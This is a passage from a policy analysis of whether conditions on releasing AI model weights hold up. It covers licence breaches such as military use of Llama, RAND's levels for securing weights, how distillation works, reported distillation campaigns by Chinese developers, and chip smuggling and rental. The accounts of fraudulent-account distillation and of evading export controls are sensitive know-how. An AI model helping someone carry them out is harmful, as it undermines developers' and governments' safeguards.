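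There appears to be no public record of anyone enforcing BLOOM's licence, whether by lawsuit or by a formal demand to stop. It is also unclear who would enforce it. BLOOM's model card, reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023), a paper on ethical and legal tools for machine learning, describes the collaborators as volunteers or people whose employers had agreed to let them take part. The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but this cannot be done to a copy kept offline.

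The lack of cases is weak evidence that people obeyed the licence. BigScience cannot detect misuse by someone who runs BLOOM privately. Better models also soon replaced BLOOM, so there may have been little misuse to punish. The image generator Stable Diffusion is a harder test, because its 2022 licence borrowed BLOOM's approach and far more people used the model. The senators' letter to Meta said people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people, which its licence did not prevent.

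### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's later licences did ban military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had ignored the ban. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights (The Japan Times, 2024). They designed the resulting model, ChatBIT, to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. Reuters also found a paper in which researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker had used Llama 2 to work on electronic warfare.

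Meta answered that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It had no practical remedy, since the researchers already had the file and a Chinese court was unlikely to help. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise argued that Llama 3's military ban is difficult to enforce once people have the weights. Days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. This left the ban in place for the American military's rivals, making it more like an export control.

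The Chinese researchers may have gained little. They described ChatBIT's performance without explaining how they had measured it, and it is not known whether the army ever used the model. Llama 2 was over a year old when the story appeared. Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reports that William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that anyone could keep China out, because its best scientists collaborate so much with American ones. Still, the terms failed against the kind of user they most needed to stop, and Meta learned of it only because the researchers had published a paper.

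### What keeping weights in would take

A developer that instead keeps its weights private must protect them from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It consulted 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies. It defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

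No one seems to have published an assessment of university clusters against RAND's levels, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on how such clusters usually work.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures | Typical university cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates | Has most of these |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, every sensitive action logged, copies tracked, outside security reviews | Has some, but users can usually copy their files anywhere |
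| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Weights reachable only through a restricted interface, several people to approve sensitive access, a programme to detect disloyal staff | Has a few, in a separate secure area if at all |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave | No |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Much stricter isolation, probably with government help | No |

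Universities build clusters to make large files easy to transfer. Hundreds of people share one machine, many log in from other institutions, and special servers send terabytes of results to partners abroad. In May 2020 attackers used login details stolen from users to break into supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, apparently to mine cryptocurrency rather than to take files. Several centres had to shut their machines to outside users. The attackers had the kind of access that someone would need to steal weights.

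Some universities keep sensitive government data in secure areas that meet SP 800-171, the federal security standard that NIH requires for its protected genomic data. That standard is only one of the many measures in RAND's SL3, so a university that meets it still lacks most of what RAND recommends against a disloyal employee.

Companies have not always protected weights much better. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI companies still sometimes keep weights on their laptops, though this is becoming less common. RAND also assumed that the models worth protecting are terabytes in size, which makes theft easier to notice, but many academic models are far smaller.

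RAND extended the framework in July 2026 to algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. Because an insight can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, the report's main recommendation is to limit each person's knowledge to what the job requires. At the top two levels, this could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Few universities could accept such rules and still teach doctoral students, hold open seminars or publish their methods.

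RAND points out that guarding particular copies of an already public model has no value. A university that plans to publish its weights therefore needs SL3 only before release, if at all. A funder that wants the weights to stay private needs to pay for security as well as training, or have the team work on a system that someone else secures.

### How close open models are to the frontier

When LLaMA leaked, people outside the major companies had few good language models to choose from. A restriction on a general-purpose model now competes with strong models that anyone can download, most of the best of them Chinese. Several groups have measured how far these open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones:

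- The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks on computer networks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.
- Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its list of findings, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of six to seven months on hacking skills in October.
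- The non-profit Mozilla estimated a gap of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It based this on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.
- Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, compared each open model with the closed models that had already matched its score on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reported in December that most open models were two to six months behind when they came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of them, trailed by 64 days.

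It is less clear that the gap is closing. In October 2025 Epoch estimated the general lag at around three months, slightly less than its 2026 figure. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

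The measurements overstate what an ordinary downloader can do. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same Chinese family as Raschka's leader, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Open models that fit on a single server score considerably lower. A foreign government or a university with a large cluster can run the biggest open models, but a small laboratory or a lone criminal would usually have to rent the hardware.

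Some licences have loosened and others have tightened as open models have improved. Meta, which once chose LLaMA's recipients one by one, kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a set of smaller models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which bans no uses, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported. Zuckerberg published a long essay alongside the models, and Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported his complaint that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories. Some Chinese developers have become stricter. Moonshot tightened its terms for Kimi K3, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest open Qwen model while releasing a smaller one under Apache, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. These terms mostly protect the developers' income.

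### The case for releasing weights with conditions

Conditions do influence institutions that have lawyers and a reputation to lose. After the leak, any company could download LLaMA, but the licence still barred commercial use, so several groups spent money on replacing it. In April 2023 a group led by the company Together began rebuilding LLaMA's training data from public sources, and a Berkeley team used the data to train OpenLLaMA, a free substitute that businesses could use. They would have had much less reason to do this if companies had been willing to ignore Meta's terms. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* likewise mentions several people whose organisations could not use Chinese open models for branding or compliance reasons, even though the files were free.

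This kind of deterrence matters to a public funder because most people who would commercialise or misapply a publicly funded model are not spies. A hospital is unlikely to build a diagnostic tool on a model whose licence forbids medical use. A condition that 95 per cent of users obey is useful if the harm grows with the number of users who break it, as with unfair automated decisions, but much less useful if a single user can cause most of the harm, for instance by adapting a model to help make a weapon.

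Conditional release can also give defenders more time. AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models lets defenders fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A limited release can extend that lag, but only until the weights leak or somebody publishes an equally good model. LLaMA's conditions held for seven days. A general-purpose model as good as the best closed ones might keep its advantage for about four months even if its weights never leaked. A model trained on unusual data, such as a national laboratory's unpublished test records, could stay ahead for years, so conditions on it are worth more effort. NIH goes further with models trained on its genomic data and does not let researchers keep the weights after a project closes.

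Signed terms and numbered copies also help a developer find out who broke an agreement. In January 2024 an unknown user posted a language model online that turned out to come from the French company Mistral. This was probably the second leak that RAND had in mind when it counted one case and "arguably two". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an older model. A funder in that position could sue, as GPT-NL's developers could, but Mensch left the file online and suggested that the person who posted it might credit Mistral.

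## Distillation and diverted computing power

Signed terms can help a developer trace a leaked file, but they do little against a rival that trains its own model on the restricted model's answers, or builds an equally good model with chips obtained despite export controls.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave "knowledge distillation" its name in 2015. Suppose a large image classifier sees a photo of a cat and has to choose between three labels. It gives each label a score: 6 for cat, 3 for fox and 0 for car. It then turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

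p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Raising it from 1 to 3 changes the teacher's probabilities for cat, fox and car from about 95, 5 and 0.2 per cent to 67, 24 and 9 per cent. An ordinary training label only identifies the photo as a cat, but the teacher's probabilities *p* also show that a cat looks more like a fox than a car. The student learns by adjusting its own probabilities *q* to make −Σ p_i ln q_i as small as possible. Each example carries more information than a plain label, so a small student can learn from fewer examples.

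Customers of a commercial chatbot normally see its text but not its full probabilities. The common method today, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, is to collect a stronger model's outputs and train another model to predict them. It has five steps:

1. Start with a student that has already learned from a large amount of ordinary text.
2. Collect questions that exercise the skill the student lacks, such as fixing software.
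3. Record the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
4. Throw out the bad answers, for instance by running the code.
5. Train the student to make each word of the remaining answers more probable.

In the last step, the penalty for each word is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the student model assigned to that word. If training raises a word's probability from 25 to 80 per cent, its penalty falls from 1.39 to 0.22.

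The method is cheap because the student only has to learn a reliable way of solving a problem, which the teacher's developer may have needed millions of attempts to find. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Stanford's Alpaca, the 2023 model built on the leaked LLaMA, used the same approach.

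In distillation, a student model trained on a teacher model's answers does not receive the teacher's weights, and it learns little about subjects that the questions leave out. Distillation also requires a good starting model and enough chips to train it.

### What the American companies reported

Soon after DeepSeek's app became popular in early 2025, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that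 clone their AI models*.

Anthropic has published the most figures. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it wrote that Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Its September report named seven companies, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the totals for four of them.

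| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | More than 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Named, no total given by Infobae |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | More than 3.4 million, June and July |

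OpenAI's figures for Moonshot are far smaller than Anthropic's. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users in July that tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. It said that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that it did not know whether one group was behind all of them. Anthropic's totals measure something different, as they cover all the exchanges it attributed to a developer.

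An exchange can be a short question or a long programming task, so the totals give only a rough idea of how much training data the developers obtained. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, roughly 50 times as much. Distilled data could not replace most of a large model's training, but 300 billion tokens would be a very large supply for the later stages, in which a model learns to reason and write code. They would cost about $7.5 million at the full price of $25 per million tokens, a small sum for a company of Alibaba's size.

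### The US government's accusations

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation. He argued that it let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for covert distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. No such penalties appear to have followed by mid-November.

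The NSA, CISA and FBI set out the fullest case on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted "billions of tokens" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

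The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the dates cannot all be right. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the stated period. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain part of the list. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released under a permissive licence, so Moonshot needed no special access to learn from it.

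The claim about Kimi K3 is plausible but limited. Fable came out in June and the export order interrupted access to it, so Moonshot had less than three weeks to use it before announcing K3. That is enough time to gather examples for the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on such a large model earlier. Only one distillation case in Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to distil Fable but gave up because the defences were too strong. If this is the case Anthropic meant, the public evidence for the claim about K3 comes only from the government.

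### The replies

Moonshot denied in July that it had made K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. None of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

In July, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was widespread in both China and the United States, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry called the advisory groundless and distillation a neutral technique, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials privately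 told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times.

The ministry has a point about double standards, since American laboratories routinely distil their own models and Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output for training. But training on your own model, or on another company's with permission, is different from opening thousands of false accounts to get round a ban on your country.

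Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it through their terms of use, which, like funding conditions, bind only those who agree to them. Export law currently does little to prevent it. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that sending questions to a model through a programming interface is not exporting the model.

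### How much distillation contributed

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay, accepts that a stronger model's outputs give a model trained on them a very good start in reasoning, but argues that Chinese progress would not slow much without them.

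Interconnected, a newsletter on technology in the United States and China, expects that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent developers, since large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers. A developer that lost access to Claude could distill Kimi instead, lawfully and on its own computers.

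The volume of traffic, 151 million exchanges, is good evidence that Chinese developers found distillation worthwhile, but poor evidence of how much it improved their models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and no developer has published such a test for a leading Chinese model. The companies making the accusations also compete with the accused, and Anthropic openly supports stricter chip controls. Most likely, distillation saved these developers months of work on particular skills, especially programming, but was not the main source of their models' general ability.

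### Smuggled chips

A developer that cannot copy a model can try to train an equal one, but it needs chips to do so. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little of this trade can be observed. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after President Trump tightened the controls in April 2025.

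If all 140,000 smuggled chips were like Nvidia's H100, were in one data centre and ran at 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks. No Chinese model had been trained with that many operations by October 2026. The chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and many may be running models for customers instead of training new ones.

Prosecutors have brought larger cases as the trade has grown:

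- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which may have contained Nvidia chips. They had allegedly misled the suppliers about who would use them.
- In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.
- In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida over shipments that included 400 older Nvidia A100 chips.
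- In December 2025 they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of chips.
- In March 2026 they charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that at least $510 million worth had gone to China within a few weeks in 2025.

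At $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $510 million would buy about 12,750 chips. Running at the same 40 per cent of full speed, they would take about seven and a half months to perform 10^26 operations, or 23 days for 10^25. If the allegation is true, one scheme could equip a serious AI laboratory. The prosecutions show that investigators can trace large shipments, but usually after the chips have arrived.

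### Rented computing power

Chinese developers could often avoid smuggling chips by renting them in another country. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on about 300 rented servers there, and planned to take the finished weights home. The *Journal* also reported that a Shanghai company had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

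Such rentals were generally lawful, but in May 2025 BIS warned providers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it does not appear to have finished the rule. ACCESS, which allocates time on publicly funded computers, checks its users' employers more closely than the law required commercial cloud companies to.

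American officials have also accused Moonshot of using banned chips. According to Park (2026), in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*, Kratsios alleged that the company had accessed servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand to get round export controls. Renting time on the servers was not clearly an offence in July 2026, so whether anyone broke the law would depend on how the servers got to Thailand and who owned them.

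The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 now covers the larger arrangements. The Indonesian cluster would be far above its threshold of roughly 760 H100 chips. A data centre just below that threshold, running all year at 40 per cent of full speed, could still perform about 10^25 operations, which Anthropic recommends as the threshold for regulating large developers. That is too little to compete with the leading developers but plenty to fine-tune a large open model or train a good specialised one.

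The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate had not passed by mid-November, would give such rules a firmer legal basis by letting the government control remote use of an item, such as a chip, the way it controls exports of the item itself. Wolf also mentioned the bill in connection with distillation. It would affect distillation less directly, since BIS would first have to put AI models back on the control list or otherwise restrict them.

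### Whether chip controls still slow training

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier. Distillation is also a sign of the chip shortage. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appealed to developers with few chips because they could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

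Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it as well as direct training. This is true of training on the collected answers, but much less true of collecting them, because the American company's own chips produce them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes a stronger argument for the controls. Laboratories with the most computing power have produced many of the main innovations, including reasoning models, and those with less have reason to copy them. On this view, the controls help to keep Chinese developers in second place but do not stop them from following closely.

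The best evidence against the controls is that, after four years of restrictions, the strongest open models, most of them Chinese, trail the closed leaders by only about four months. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that Moonshot conceded K3 had a "noticeable gap" in user experience behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 was close enough to alarm the White House. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which also suggests that a developer can come near the frontier with fewer chips than American officials once assumed.

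Nobody knows how small the gap would be without the controls, and the US government has changed them so often that their effect is hard to isolate. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, agreed in December to sales of the more powerful H200, and announced further restrictions in November 2026. The controls probably slow the largest training runs and limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve, but they do very little to prevent the development of a model that needs only a few hundred chips.

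### How many months a restriction buys

Suppose a funder requires a team to keep a model's weights private, and a rival could use an equally good open model *G* months later. If the weights never leak, the restriction delays the rival by at most *G* months. If they leak after *L* months, the delay is at most the shorter of *G* and *L*. LLaMA's weights leaked after a week, so its restrictions delayed rivals by at most a week.

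The funder cannot know *L* in advance but can estimate the risk. If the chance of a leak is steady at a rate of *h* per month, the average delay is

(1 − e^(−hG)) / h

The table applies this to three kinds of model. Four months is the current gap for general ability, and 6.5 months is the middle of Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking skills. The three-year figure for a scientific model trained on private data is an assumption.

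| Restricted model | Months until an open model matches it | Delay with no leak | Leak risk of 2% a month | Leak risk of 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, at the frontier | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Hacking skills, at the frontier | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Scientific, private data | 36 | 36.0 | 25.7 | 9.7 |

Better security that cuts the monthly risk from 10 to 2 per cent adds only about two weeks to the delay for the general-purpose model, but 16 months for the scientific model. A funder with a limited security budget should therefore spend it on the scientific model.

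Even the first row overstates the delay for most publicly funded projects, because it assumes the team has matched the best closed model. If the team's general-purpose model is three months behind the frontier, restricting it delays access to comparable capabilities by one month. If it is six months behind, as nearly all university models are, a better open model already exists and restricting the team's model adds no delay.

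A narrow model faces no competition from open models if its training data are hard to get, but a narrow subject alone does not prevent that competition. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, in May 2024 without releasing the weights. Six months later, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy. They could do this quickly because the most important training data, a database of protein structures, were public. DeepMind released its own weights to academics the same month.

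The model of reactor steel in the Genesis Mission example depends on a national laboratory's unpublished test results. To reproduce them, a rival would have to expose its own samples to radiation, which can take years. Chip controls would not protect the model, because if it took 10^22 operations to train, a single server with eight H100s could do the work in about 36 days. The funder's control over who sees the test results therefore matters more than any rule on chips.

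Distillation threatens even this model if the team sells online access to it. A model that predicts one property from a short list of ingredients can be easier to imitate than a chatbot, because a customer can cover most of the useful combinations with a manageable number of queries. If distillation let a rival catch up in 12 months instead of 36, the average delay at a 2 per cent leak risk would fall from 25.7 months to 10.7.

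Limits on use can slow distillation. If a good imitation takes 100,000 answers, a customer restricted to 50 a day would need about five and a half years to collect them. But 50 a day might be too few for genuine engineers, and a rival with several accounts would be faster, so the team would also have to know who its customers are. The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers would sometimes get worse answers without knowing it. That would be a poor defence for a model of reactor steel, because an engineer wrongly suspected of distillation could get a wrong estimate of when a component will crack.
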